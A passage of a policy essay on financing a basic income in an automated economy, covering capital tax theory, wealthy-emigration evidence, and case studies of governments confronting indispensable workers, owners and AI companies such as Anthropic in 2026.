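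Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a blog post about inequality after very advanced AI, gives a reason to expect the reverse. Voters may tolerate great fortunes today because the economy needs capitalism for growth. They might be less generous to rich people who no longer do anything useful, and according to the post, it is pretty likely that governments would then tax those fortunes. If AI chose and managed the investments, owners would have little left to contribute that a government had to persuade them to provide, though they would still have the legal right to refuse.

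#### Taxes that leave investment alone

How much the need for private investment limits redistribution depends on the tax. In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model to test the theory that this need constrains governments, and found it false in a static sense. With the right taxes and transfers in place, almost any split of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment. But a policy that does not reduce investment once it is in force can still reduce it while people are waiting for the policy to take effect.

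In a later article, *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995) concluded that even when money can cross borders, governments can collect substantial taxes on uninvested profits without affecting private investment, as long as investors do not expect the taxes to rise.

Suppose an owner has $100 of profit and can spend it now or invest it for a year at a 10% return. The government taxes only profit the owner takes out to spend.

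| Tax this year | Tax next year | Owner can spend now | Or invest and spend next year | Return from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $100 | $110 | 10% |
| 40% | 40% | $60 | $66 | 10% |
| None | 40% | $100 | $66 | −34% |

A steady 40% tax takes 40% of the owner's spending whenever it happens, so investing is as attractive as it was without the tax. In the last row, the owner knows the tax is coming and rushes to take the money out. Once the tax is in force and the owner expects it to stay at 40%, investing makes sense again.

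This matters for a basic income because automation could push taxes on capital up for decades. Suppose an economy has 100 to spend after investment, 60 as wages and 40 as profits that owners take out, and needs 25 for transfers. A 35% tax on the wages raises 21, and a 10% tax on the profits raises the other 4. If automation then cuts wages to 10 and raises profits to 90, the wage tax raises only 3.5, and the tax on profits has to rise to about 24%, an increase that investors can anticipate.

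The damage from an expected tax rise depends heavily on its pace. If everyone expects the tax to jump from 10% to 24% next year, an investment that would have returned 10% loses about 7%. If the tax rises evenly over 20 years, the same investment still returns about 9%. A surprise increase would avoid the problem once, but owners would then expect another. A legislator should therefore worry more about spending years debating a large tax rise than about the tax itself.

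The model's tax depends on telling investment from consumption, which is hard in a highly automated economy. If a family buys robots to cook and clean for it, that is consumption, but its accountants will call it an investment, just as they would if the same robots ran a factory. The theory also assumes that owners care about returns, so it does not cover owners who would accept a loss to defeat a government they disliked.

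#### What happened in practice

Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, looked at 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984. Low business investment was associated with cuts in corporate taxes, and the cuts were larger during economic crises. But the effect was relatively small, and Swank concluded that governments have choices. Some may have cut the taxes as part of a wider plan to keep investment up while looking after their voters. These economies still needed most of their workers, who could push back against employers. The results therefore show that owners' control of investment did not dictate policy then, but not what would happen if workers could no longer push back.

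A government's beliefs about a threat can influence policy as much as the threat itself. In October 2017 the Dutch government announced that it would abolish its tax on dividends, at a cost later put at €1.9 billion a year. The consumer goods company Unilever was choosing between Britain and the Netherlands for a single headquarters. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, insisted that jobs were at stake, although the government's own forecasting bureau expected no gain in employment. By September 2018 only 13% of voters supported the plan, but the government kept to it. In October Unilever's shareholders rejected the move to Rotterdam, and the government dropped the plan within days. For a year, Unilever's option to move had influenced the government more than the polls had.

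### Whether a cheap payment is worth fighting

Producers with plenty of leverage might still not use it against a basic income, because a fixed payment takes a smaller share of output as the economy grows. A payment that costs 25% of output would cost 2.5% after output had grown tenfold. An Astral Codex Ten post describes a version of this in which tiny transfers and private charity would be enough to let the poor "live like kings", though it also points to a strong objection.

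An economy that grows by 2% a year takes about 116 years to grow tenfold. At 10% a year it takes 24 years, and at 30% about 9. Unless growth becomes much faster than it is in rich countries now, the payment would remain expensive for the whole working life of anyone now voting on it.

If the growth does come, a shutdown becomes a poor way to save money. Suppose the producers receive everything except the basic income. At the start they earn 75 a year, and stopping the payment for a year would save them 25, which they earn in about four months. After tenfold growth they earn 975 a year, so they earn 25 in about nine days. Ending the payment for good would save 25 every year, so a longer shutdown could still pay off, but the longest one that would pay off is about 13 times shorter than before the growth.

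Producers could also lobby to end the payment. In an economy the size of America's, with output of roughly $30 trillion a year, a payment that takes 25% of output costs about $7.5 trillion a year. If its real value stays fixed, it will still cost that much after the economy has grown tenfold. A $10 billion campaign with a 1% chance of ending the payment for a single year would be a good bet, because the expected saving is $75 billion. If a million households shared the bill for the payment, each would be tempted to let the others fund the campaign. A hundred producers would find it much easier to cooperate, since each would have $75 billion a year at stake.

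The abundance argument also does not show that producers would want to pay, because a low price is not a reason to pay. Foreign aid is a discouraging comparison, since only a handful of rich countries now meet the target of 0.7% of national income that the United Nations set in 1970. Unlike recipients of foreign aid, however, recipients of a basic income could vote in the country that pays them.

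#### Falling behind on land

A payment that always buys the same manufactured goods may still buy less and less of things whose supply is fixed. Astral Codex Ten expects things such as land on Earth and authentic works of art to rise sharply in value.

Suppose everyone spends a fifth of their income on land. At the start, recipients have 25 and the rest of society has 75, so recipients spend 5 out of a total of 20 and occupy a quarter of the land. After total income grows tenfold, recipients still have 25 and still spend 5, but total spending on land has risen to 200, so they occupy only 2.5% of the land. To keep their original quarter they would have to pay 50, twice their entire income. They would have as much food and clothing as before, and perhaps far better medicine, but a tenth of the space.

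Saving would not necessarily close the gap. In a deliberately extreme scenario from Astral Codex Ten, investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invests $25,000, half of a $50,000 basic income, has $25 million at the start of the second year, while a billionaire who invested everything has $1 trillion. The billionaire is still 40,000 times richer, and that ratio determines who gets scarce goods such as a house by the sea.

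A legislator could prevent this by setting the basic income at 25% of output instead of a fixed amount. Recipients would then keep their quarter of the land. But after tenfold growth the payment would cost 250, and the producers would have as much reason to fight it as they did at the start. A payment that rose to 75 would cost 7.5% of output and give recipients 7.5% of the land, three times what the fixed payment would leave them.

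## Checking how far a narrow tax base can threaten to leave

Producers can also escape paying for a basic income without stopping production. A founder can move abroad, and a company can change its legal home or the country where it reports its profits. Because their output continues, they can lose less by leaving than by striking. How much this threat matters depends on how few people pay the tax and how easily they can move.

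### Who would be left to pay

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect the main source of tax revenue to change twice as AI advances. Today taxes on wages raise the most, and taxes on consumption and capital supplement them. Once machines do most of the work, even the best wage tax raises almost nothing compared with output, and consumption taxes become the main source. Later still, AI systems might use most of what they produce, for example to build more computing power. People would then buy little of that output, so governments would have to tax the capital itself. In a simple version of the model, the best annual tax rate on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%.

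The number of net taxpayers could fall at each step. Tens of millions of workers pay tax on wages, and few could easily move abroad. A consumption tax could have fewer net payers, even though everyone who spends pays it, because recipients pay it out of money the government has just given them. Someone who spends a $20,000 basic income under a 25% sales tax hands back $4,000, and the other $16,000 has to come from people who spend more than they receive.

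Korinek and Lockwood also prove that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. A 25% tax added to prices, for example, is equivalent to a 20% tax on both. So when wages have almost disappeared, nearly all of the burden falls on people who already hold wealth. A tax on AI capital is not levied on shoppers.

Even a narrow tax base can have many payers. If millions of pension accounts held a country's capital, a tax on capital would have millions of payers. The base becomes dangerously narrow when the tax falls only on those at the very top, or when a few companies report most of the profit.

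### The highest rate worth charging

Economists have a formula for the top tax rate that raises the most money when taxpayers can emigrate. James Mirrlees analysed the problem in 1982, and a 2013 review by Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez gives a version simple enough to work out by hand:

revenue-maximising top rate = 1 ÷ (1 + a·e + m)

- **a** describes how thick the top of the income distribution is. It equals the average income in the top bracket divided by the gap between that average and the point where the bracket starts. If the bracket starts at $500,000 and people in it average $1.5 million, a is 1.5. A lower number means a thicker top.
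- **e** measures how much reported income responds to tax. If e is 0.25, a 1% fall in the share of an extra dollar that people keep makes them report 0.25% less income.
- **m** measures how readily people move. If m is 0.5, the same 1% fall makes 0.5% of them leave.

If 1,000 people in that bracket earn a combined $1 billion above the threshold, raising their tax rate from 50% to 51% brings in an extra $10 million before they respond. The share they keep falls from 50% to 49%, a 2% drop, so each reports about $7,500 less income and the government loses $3.75 million in tax. If m is 0.5, ten people also leave. Each had been paying $500,000 in tax on income above the threshold, so the government loses another $5 million but still gains $1.25 million overall. If m is 1, twenty people leave, and the increase loses money.

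With a at 1.5 and e at 0.25, the best rate falls quickly as people become more mobile:

| m | Revenue-maximising top rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 53% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 1.6 | 34% |

A society with income more concentrated at the top could set a slightly higher tax rate, unless the people at the top were also more willing to leave. Among California's billionaires, average wealth above any high threshold is about 4.5 times the threshold, according to *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026). That implies a Pareto parameter *a* of about 1.3. If top incomes were distributed the same way, the best rate without emigration would be about 75%.

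The formula makes several assumptions that might not hold in an automated economy. It assumes the top bracket contains many people, so that a slightly higher tax makes a few more of them leave. If ten people pay most of the tax, their average response is a poor guide to whether the largest payer will leave. The formula also assumes that other countries' taxes stay fixed and that people who leave pay no exit tax. It ignores any jobs or other tax revenue that leave with them, and gives no weight to what the taxpayers themselves lose. The 53% limit covers everything the government takes from an extra dollar, including payroll and sales taxes, so the income tax rate would have to be lower than 53%.

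### How many people actually move

The formula needs an accurate estimate of m, which few researchers have measured. Kleven, Landais and colleagues (2020), in *Taxation and Migration*, found only a dozen or so papers with direct evidence on personal income taxes. Comparing countries does not isolate the effect of taxes, because countries with high top tax rates tend to have more well-paid foreigners. Belgium and the United States, for example, attract them for other reasons.

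A Danish tax break gave researchers a cleaner test. From 1991, foreigners who took very well-paid jobs in Denmark could pay a flat 30% for up to three years, when the normal top rate was 68%. For the previous ten years, the number of foreigners earning just above the qualifying salary had followed the same trend as the number just below it. Afterwards, the number above more than doubled relative to the number below, which gives an m of 1.6. The number grew more than fivefold in sport and entertainment but less than doubled in other industries.

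The same tax break was open to Danes who had lived abroad for at least three years, and hardly any of them came home for it. Part of the gap between foreigners and citizens is arithmetic. If a country has 1,000 well-paid foreigners and 50,000 well-paid citizens, 100 moves change the first group by 10% and the second by 0.2%. Estimates from other places vary just as widely:

| Who could move | Where | Estimated m |
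|---|---|---|
| High-earning foreigners | Into Denmark | 1.6 |
| Danes living abroad | Back to Denmark | 0.02 |
| Top footballers, foreign | 14 European countries | 1 |
| Top footballers, home-grown | 14 European countries | 0.15 |
| Best-paid 1% | Between Spanish regions | 0.85 |
| Star scientists | Between US states | 1.8 |
| Millionaires | Between US states | 0.1 |

The low figure for American millionaires comes from Cristobal Young and co-authors (2016), who studied 13 years of tax returns from everyone in the country who reported an income of at least $1 million. About 2.4% of them changed state in a given year, compared with 2.9% of the whole population. Rich people tend to have a spouse, school-age children and a business, all of which make moving harder. Most of the tax effect the researchers found came from moves to Florida, which may owe as much to the weather as to taxes.

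These estimates help a national government more than a small one. Kleven and colleagues point out that m must be larger for smaller jurisdictions, because there are more places just outside them, and would be zero for a tax that covered the world. For a country that taxes citizens and foreigners alike, they put the average m close to zero. They also see no general race to the bottom, since top tax rates fell in the 1980s but have stayed roughly flat since.

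Most of this evidence concerns people who work for their income, but the main taxpayers in an automated economy would live on what they own. Owners can move abroad without quitting a job, or stay and move their money abroad. Kleven and colleagues cite a study of leaked offshore records that estimated the richest 0.01% of Scandinavians evade about a quarter of their tax.

Using official records from Sweden and Denmark and three large reforms, Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing top wealth*, found that raising the top wealth-tax rate by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2%. A one-point increase is big, since it takes a fifth of the return on wealth that earns 5% a year. When business owners leave, their companies suffer, but the effect on the whole economy is small. Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that the same increase lowers employment by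 0.02% and investment by 0.07%.

Norway saw a sharper response. In November 2021 a new government proposed raising the top wealth-tax rate from 0.85% to 1.1% and the tax on dividends from about 32% to 35%, both from 2022. Blandhol (2025), in *Curbing Tax Flight?*, compared households worth more than 100 million kroner (roughly $10 million) with households worth 15 to 25 million, whose average wealth-tax rate barely changed. The share of the richer group leaving the country each year rose from 0.2% to more than 2%, while the share of the other group did not change significantly. Those who left were about twice as rich as those who stayed, and in 2021 they had paid about 2.3% of all wealth tax. Revenue at companies whose owners left fell by 12.6% compared with companies whose owners stayed.

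A country can manage losing 2% of its richest households in one year, but if it lost 2% every year, nearly half would be gone after 30 years. The data end in 2022, so they cannot show whether the departures continued. In Blandhol's long-run model they do, and wealth-tax revenue eventually falls by more than 80%, but Norway's output falls by only 1.3%. Many emigrants keep their Norwegian companies, and lower taxes abroad let them invest more. If the model is right, a country could keep almost all of its production and still lose most of the tax it meant to collect from the owners, which would make a basic income harder to fund.

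### Three governments that faced the threat

Averages are a poor guide to what a government does when a few large taxpayers might leave. Ireland risked losing companies' profits, Delaware risked losing their legal registrations, and California risked losing its billionaires.

#### Ireland

Ireland collected about €28 billion of corporation tax in 2024, excluding back taxes from Apple, up from €4.6 billion ten years earlier. The 2024 figure was more than a quarter of the country's tax revenue, and ten companies, most of them American, typically pay more than half of the corporation tax. Shared equally, €28 billion would give every resident about €5,200 a year. A basic income funded this way would depend on the decisions of those few companies.

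In August 2016 the European Commission found that Ireland had given Apple illegal tax advantages, and ordered it to collect up to €13 billion plus interest. The Irish government challenged the order in court because it wanted to protect the country's reputation among all multinational companies as a place with predictable taxes. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had warned that the ruling would harm investment and jobs in Europe, but he also said that Apple remained committed to Ireland. Apple and the other large taxpayers stayed. The European Union's highest court ruled against Ireland and Apple in September 2024, and Ireland received about €14 billion.

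Ireland also gave up its 12.5% tax rate for the largest companies. In 2021 it joined an international agreement on a minimum rate of 15%, which it has applied since 2024, and receipts continued to grow. The fear that companies would leave led the government to resist a windfall for eight years, but they never left. Raising the rate proved safe when many competing countries were doing the same.

#### Delaware

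About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, a state of about a million people. Registration taxes and fees bring in around $2 billion a year, between a quarter and a third of the state's general revenue. A company can leave without moving any employees, because leaving only changes which state's law governs disputes between its managers and shareholders.

In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Musk told companies never to incorporate there, and Tesla moved its registration to Texas that June. Early in 2025 Dropbox announced a move to Nevada, and newspapers reported that Meta was considering leaving. In March 2025 Delaware changed its corporate law, making it easier for controlling shareholders to protect their deals from lawsuits and reducing the internal records other shareholders can demand. Some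 companies left anyway, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that summer.

The actual departures cost the state very little. Delaware charges a company at most $250,000 a year in franchise tax, so losing 100 of the largest would cost at most $25 million, a little over 1% of the revenue from registrations. The state feared that lawyers would get into the habit of sending new companies elsewhere. Thousands of small payers can therefore put as much pressure on a government as a few big ones, if moving is cheap and each watches what the others do. The companies also won a concession unrelated to tax, which left ordinary shareholders worse off.

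#### California

In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of the state's billionaires, payable over five years and mostly meant for health care. Boll and colleagues put those billionaires' wealth at $2.3 trillion in July and estimated that the tax would raise about $100 billion. Saez had advised on the tax's design without pay. Shared among all Californians, the money would have come to a one-time payment of about $2,500 each.

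Governor Gavin Newsom warned that the tax would drive the richest residents away. *California's Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin bought a $42 million house on the Nevada side of Lake Tahoe and put more than $100 million into the campaign against the tax.

The tax would have applied to billionaires who lived in California on 1 January 2026, about five weeks after the final text came out. Six of the state's 214 billionaires reportedly left in time, and *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax* (Munis, 2026) puts the tax they would have owed at $27 billion. Fewer than 3% of the payers would therefore have provided more than a quarter of the expected revenue. *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act* (Jaros and Rauh, 2026) similarly estimates that 28.6% of the tax base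 had left.

Boll and colleagues doubt that all of these moves would have counted. California's residence rules are strict, and Brin still worked in Silicon Valley and spent about half his time in the state. Of the four richest, they think only Larry Page, Google's other co-founder, could plausibly have argued that he had left. If Page and three smaller billionaires had succeeded, the estimate would have dropped from $104 billion to $89 billion. The tax failed, so no court will decide whether these moves counted.

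The two teams disagree even more about the income tax that departing billionaires would stop paying. Jaros and Rauh expect the wealth tax to raise only about $30 billion, partly because they allow for courts striking down some of it. They then subtract decades of lost income tax and conclude that California would be $38.9 billion worse off. Boll and colleagues reply that billionaires pay only about $3.2 billion a year in state income tax, 2.4% of the total, because they rarely sell their shares. Page and Brin together paid an average of $128 million a year in state income tax on their Google wealth, while the wealth tax would have cost them more than $25 billion.

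The disagreement is mostly about how long the people who leave stay away. A permanent loss of $1 billion a year is worth $67 billion today at a discount rate of 1.5%, and $20 billion at 5%. Boll and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to leave permanently over a one-time tax. That is true if people believe the tax will come only once, but some of those leaving expected another. If those people were right, California would also have collected the later taxes from everyone who stayed, and a calculation that assumes one tax and permanent departures leaves that money out. Croucher reports that the state's Legislative Analyst expected tens of billions in revenue and possible losses of less than $1 billion a year.

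Investment in California's companies did not suffer while the vote was pending. The state's start-ups received 81.6% of all investment in American start-ups in the first half of 2026, compared with an average of 47.7% from 2006 to 2024. A few AI companies account for most of the increase.

Voters rejected the tax by 52% to 48%. Billionaires had spent $378 million against it (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*), less than 0.4% of what the tax might have raised. Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets. Billionaires put $159 million into that campaign, and Newsom endorsed it (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). Only another popular vote can undo the ban (ABC News, 2026, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*).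 The union behind the tax had offered in June to cut the rate to 2%, but Newsom's office still called it flawed. The union plans to try again in 2028.

The result does not show that fear of departures swayed voters more than the advertising did, because they heard both arguments together. On the same day, Californians made higher income-tax rates permanent for people earning more than about $371,000, and voters in Washington state upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million. Croucher thinks Californians are willing to tax the rich but not to bet on the very richest staying. But ABC News notes that opponents of the wealth tax outspent supporters ten to one, and that the Washington campaign was far cheaper. Either way, a handful of departures and a large campaign budget helped to defeat one tax and block future ones. A permanent basic income would need an annual tax, which a surprise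 cut-off date cannot protect.

### Collecting the tax when the payer moves

Governments can charge people for leaving, tax something that cannot leave, or agree with other governments to tax the payer wherever they go.

An exit tax usually treats people who leave as if they had sold everything that day, and taxes the gain. France, Spain and the United States have one. It is well suited to taxing founders, since Boll and colleagues estimate that unrealised gains make up at least 80% of California billionaires' wealth. The United States also taxes its citizens wherever they live, so an American has to give up citizenship to escape federal tax. Escaping California's tax only requires settling in another state, and a state that charged people for moving within the country would face a constitutional challenge.

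In Blandhol's model, a tax of 1% of a company's market value, due when the owner emigrates, keeps more of the most productive entrepreneurs in Norway and turns the effect of the wealth-tax reform on output from slightly negative to positive. But the owner of a company worth $100 million would pay $1 million to leave and could then save about $1.1 million in wealth tax every year, so the charge would stop only people who were already close to staying. A much higher charge would stop more of them, but it might also persuade founders to start their companies somewhere else. It would have little effect on anyone who left before their company was worth much, and announcing it in advance would give owners a reason to leave before it took effect.

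Taxing companies where their customers live removes most of the reward for moving. California already does this with its corporate tax. If Tesla makes 20% of its American sales there, it owes California tax on 20% of its American profits, wherever Musk lives. To escape, Tesla would have to stop selling cars in California, which would cost far more than changing an address. Korinek and Lockwood recommend a similar approach for AI services, using existing sales taxes to tax what households buy but not what businesses use.

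A sales-based tax still leaves gaps. An owner can live and spend abroad, and Carvalho's self-sufficient family would have no sales to tax. A small country may not dare to tax a supplier that could stop selling to it. Foreign governments can also defend their companies. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

International minimum taxes make low-tax countries less attractive. Under the 2021 agreement, if a very large company pays less than 15% on its profits in one country, other countries where it operates can collect the difference. Governments weakened this in January 2026, when they agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the rules that let other countries collect. Most of the leading AI companies are American. Countries can still apply the minimum to profits within their own borders. Even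 with full enforcement, 15% would not be enough for a generous payment. In an economy of 100 where profits are 90, it would raise 13.5, about half of what is needed for a basic income that costs 25. A higher minimum would need agreement among governments that gain unequally from it, and Kleven and colleagues thought broad coordination unlikely in the near future even within the European Union.

Land cannot leave. A tax on the value of land, excluding buildings, does not reduce the supply of land. Korinek and Lockwood expect such taxes, including those on radio spectrum and unique datasets, to become more valuable as wages shrink, but they say these taxes can raise only limited revenue today. If people spent a fifth of their income on land, as in the earlier example, a tax of half that amount would raise 10 out of a total income of 100. Together with the minimum tax on profits, it would come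 close to paying for a basic income that costs 25.

Land values also depend on who wants to live and build in a place, so a land tax would raise less if many rich people left. A larger obstacle is that millions of voters own their homes and may oppose the tax. In 1978 Californians passed Proposition 13, which still caps property taxes on homes at about 1% of assessed value and limits how fast that value can rise.

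## Checking whether governments can override a small indispensable group

When a small group of producers stops work or refuses the government's terms, the government can do more than tax them. It can dismiss them, order them back to work, run their equipment itself or forbid them to sell. Governments have tried all of these, with mixed results.

| Dispute | Who refused | What they withheld | Government's response | Outcome |
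|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air traffic control, 1981 | About 13,000 controllers | Work, illegally | Dismissed 11,345 of them | Government won |
| Spanish air traffic control, 2010 | Most of about 2,400 controllers | Work, by reporting sick | Put them under military authority | Government won in a day |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Over 700 of about 770 staff | Threatened to leave | None | Staff won in five days |
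| US east-coast ports, 2024 | About 45,000 dockworkers | Work, legally | Pressed the employers to pay more | Union won |
| British Steel, 2025 | One owner | Raw materials for its furnaces | Took control of the plant | Furnaces stayed lit |
| Nexperia, 2025 | One owner | Assurances that production would stay in Europe | Took control of major decisions | Government backed off after seven weeks |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | One company | Consent to two military uses | Blacklisted the company | Still in court |
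| Anthropic's newest models, 2026 | One company | Agreement to withdraw a model | Banned foreign access | Company complied; ban lifted after 18 days |

### When workers refuse

American air traffic controllers seemed indispensable. In August 1981 about 13,000 of the 17,500 walked out, asking for higher pay and a 32-hour week. Federal employees have no right to strike, and President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed those who stayed out.

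Planes kept flying because the Federal Aviation Administration had drawn up a plan the year before. It cut flights at busy airports and staffed the towers with supervisors, military controllers and the controllers who had not struck. Airlines were soon running about three-quarters of their usual flights. Pilots did not join the strike, and polls showed most Americans backing Reagan. But the agency needed about ten years to rebuild its workforce. Reagan could accept that because the country could manage with fewer flights for a while, whereas it might not have managed as long with less electricity.

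Spain had no such plan. On 3 December 2010, at the start of a holiday weekend, controllers called in sick en masse after the government issued a decree on their working hours. The airspace closed and more than 600,000 passengers were stuck. The government sent in the military that night and the next day declared a state of alarm, the first since Spain's return to democracy. Controllers who disobeyed now risked prison under military law. That threat got them back to work without the army having to replace them, and flights resumed that afternoon. Few Spaniards sympathised with the controllers, who earned about €200,000 a year on average, but the arbitrator who settled the dispute two months later left their average pay roughly unchanged.

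American dockworkers struck legally on 1 October 2024 at ports from Maine to Texas. President Joe Biden could have asked a court to order them back to work for 80 days, but with an election five weeks away he declined, and his officials pressed the employers instead. The strike ended after three days with a 62% pay rise over six years. The two sides reached a deal on automation in January 2025, after President-elect Donald Trump sided with the union. The contract keeps a ban on fully automated equipment until 2030. Ports can add semi-automated cranes, but they have to hire a worker for each extra one. In terms of the imaginary port described earlier, the dockers had the power to close the port, and they used it to slow the introduction of machines that would have taken that power away.

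On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Within three days, nearly all the employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. The staff won his return without a union or a strike. They were united and had another employer waiting, and almost all of the company's value depended on them. A government in the board's place could perhaps have blocked Microsoft from hiring them, but it could not have made them work.

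### When an owner refuses

Automation would shift bargaining power towards owners, so the two disputes with owners may be better guides than the strikes.

In April 2025 British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, had turned down £500 million in public aid and was no longer ordering enough iron ore and coal to keep the company's two blast furnaces alight. A furnace that goes cold is very hard to restart. Parliament met on a Saturday and that day passed a law that let ministers direct the plant and buy the materials, while Jingye kept its shares. The existing steelworkers wanted the furnaces to stay open, so the government did not need to find new ones.

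The Dutch government had a harder time with Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips used in cars. In September 2025 it took control of the company's major decisions, fearing that the owner would move production and know-how out of Europe. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in China, which handled about 70% of the chips made in Europe. Carmakers ran short of chips, and in November the minister suspended the order. His legal power over the company's operations in the Netherlands was not enough because one step of production was in China.

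With AI, most countries would be closer to the Dutch position. A government can seize a data centre on its own soil, but not the next shipment of chips or a model that the owner keeps abroad. The data centre would also lose value quickly as its processors wore out.

### Two clashes over AI in 2026

The United States is the exception because most of the leading AI companies are within its reach, and it has fought one of them twice this year.

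The Pentagon had been using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In autumn 2025 it told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February and made two alternative threats. He could treat Anthropic as a danger to national security by labelling it a supply-chain risk, a category Congress created with sabotage by adversaries in mind, or he could treat it as essential to national security by using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

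Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with it.

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic's existing model in months, but a better model gave the company back some of its leverage. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. But the Pentagon gave itself six months to phase Claude out. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally approved the label, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei about a draft contract to say "we are very close here". In April, Anthropic announced a more capable model, Mythos, and news reports soon followed that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying it.

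The courts have split. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also said the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Within days a Pentagon official said the "supply chain risk" label still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

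He had a point, because the Pentagon had also applied the label under a second law, which Anthropic was challenging in a different court. In April that court declined to suspend the label, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives this account and adds that Anthropic had warned of cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. On 25 September the judges upheld the label by two to one. The majority thought that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson,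 argued that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Lin's ruling was still in effect, so the Pentagon could refuse to buy from Anthropic but could not bar its contractors from all other business with the company.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. So far the Pentagon has removed Anthropic as a supplier but has not been able to make it drop its two restrictions. Anthropic has been able to bear the consequences.

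The second clash was much quicker. At 5:21pm on 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that hostile users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law, and that this order did not meet that standard.

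The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Amodei had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a long fight expensive. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned investors in its prospectus that something similar could happen again. OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, the German broadcaster DW reported.

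These disputes are good evidence that Washington can badly hurt a leading AI company within hours. They are weaker evidence that it could do without such companies, because rival companies were still selling. If all the companies had refused together, Hegseth would have had no other vendors to mention. Anthropic also never tried to extract anything by cutting off a customer, since it wanted to keep selling on its own terms.

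A hospital outside the United States that relied on Fable lost it overnight, whatever its own government thought. This was the kind of shutdown Carvalho worries about, except that a state ordered it.

Whether a company can cut off a customer also depends on how the customer receives the model. Lin found that once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. Ordinary customers, who use the model through the company's own service, lost access in an evening. A government that fears a sudden cut-off should therefore insist on holding its own copy and the computers to run it, so that the company could withhold only the next version.

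### What decides who wins

Replacement workers were Reagan's biggest advantage, but the Spanish government won without any. Legal power helped in both cases, but it works only if the government is willing to use it, and the dockworkers benefited because theirs was not. Public opinion seems to decide whether a government uses its powers. Both groups of controllers were unpopular, whereas the dockworkers had supporters in both parties.

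A divided group is easier to beat. Thousands of American air traffic controllers stayed at work during the 1981 strike or went back, and AI companies compete for the contracts that their rivals lose. OpenAI's employees, by contrast, were almost unanimous in threatening to leave in 2023 unless the board reinstated Sam Altman.

A government also has to be able to use the people or machines it takes. Threatening air traffic controllers with prison works because the government can check whether they have landed a plane, but it cannot easily check whether a conscripted researcher is trying to have good ideas. Machines are easier to commandeer than people, both for this reason and because most countries' laws forbid forced labour but let the state take property if it pays for it. But how useful the machines are depends on the staff, spare parts and updates that come with them.

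In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The owners got the mills back, and a 53-day strike followed. Legislators who want a government to be able to keep essential machines running should write that power into law before anyone threatens to switch them off.

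These cases probably make governments look somewhat stronger than they are. Disputes become famous when governments fight them, and governments prefer to fight when they expect to win. When a government gives way early, as the Dutch government did when it promised to abolish its dividend tax, there is no strike to include among the cases.

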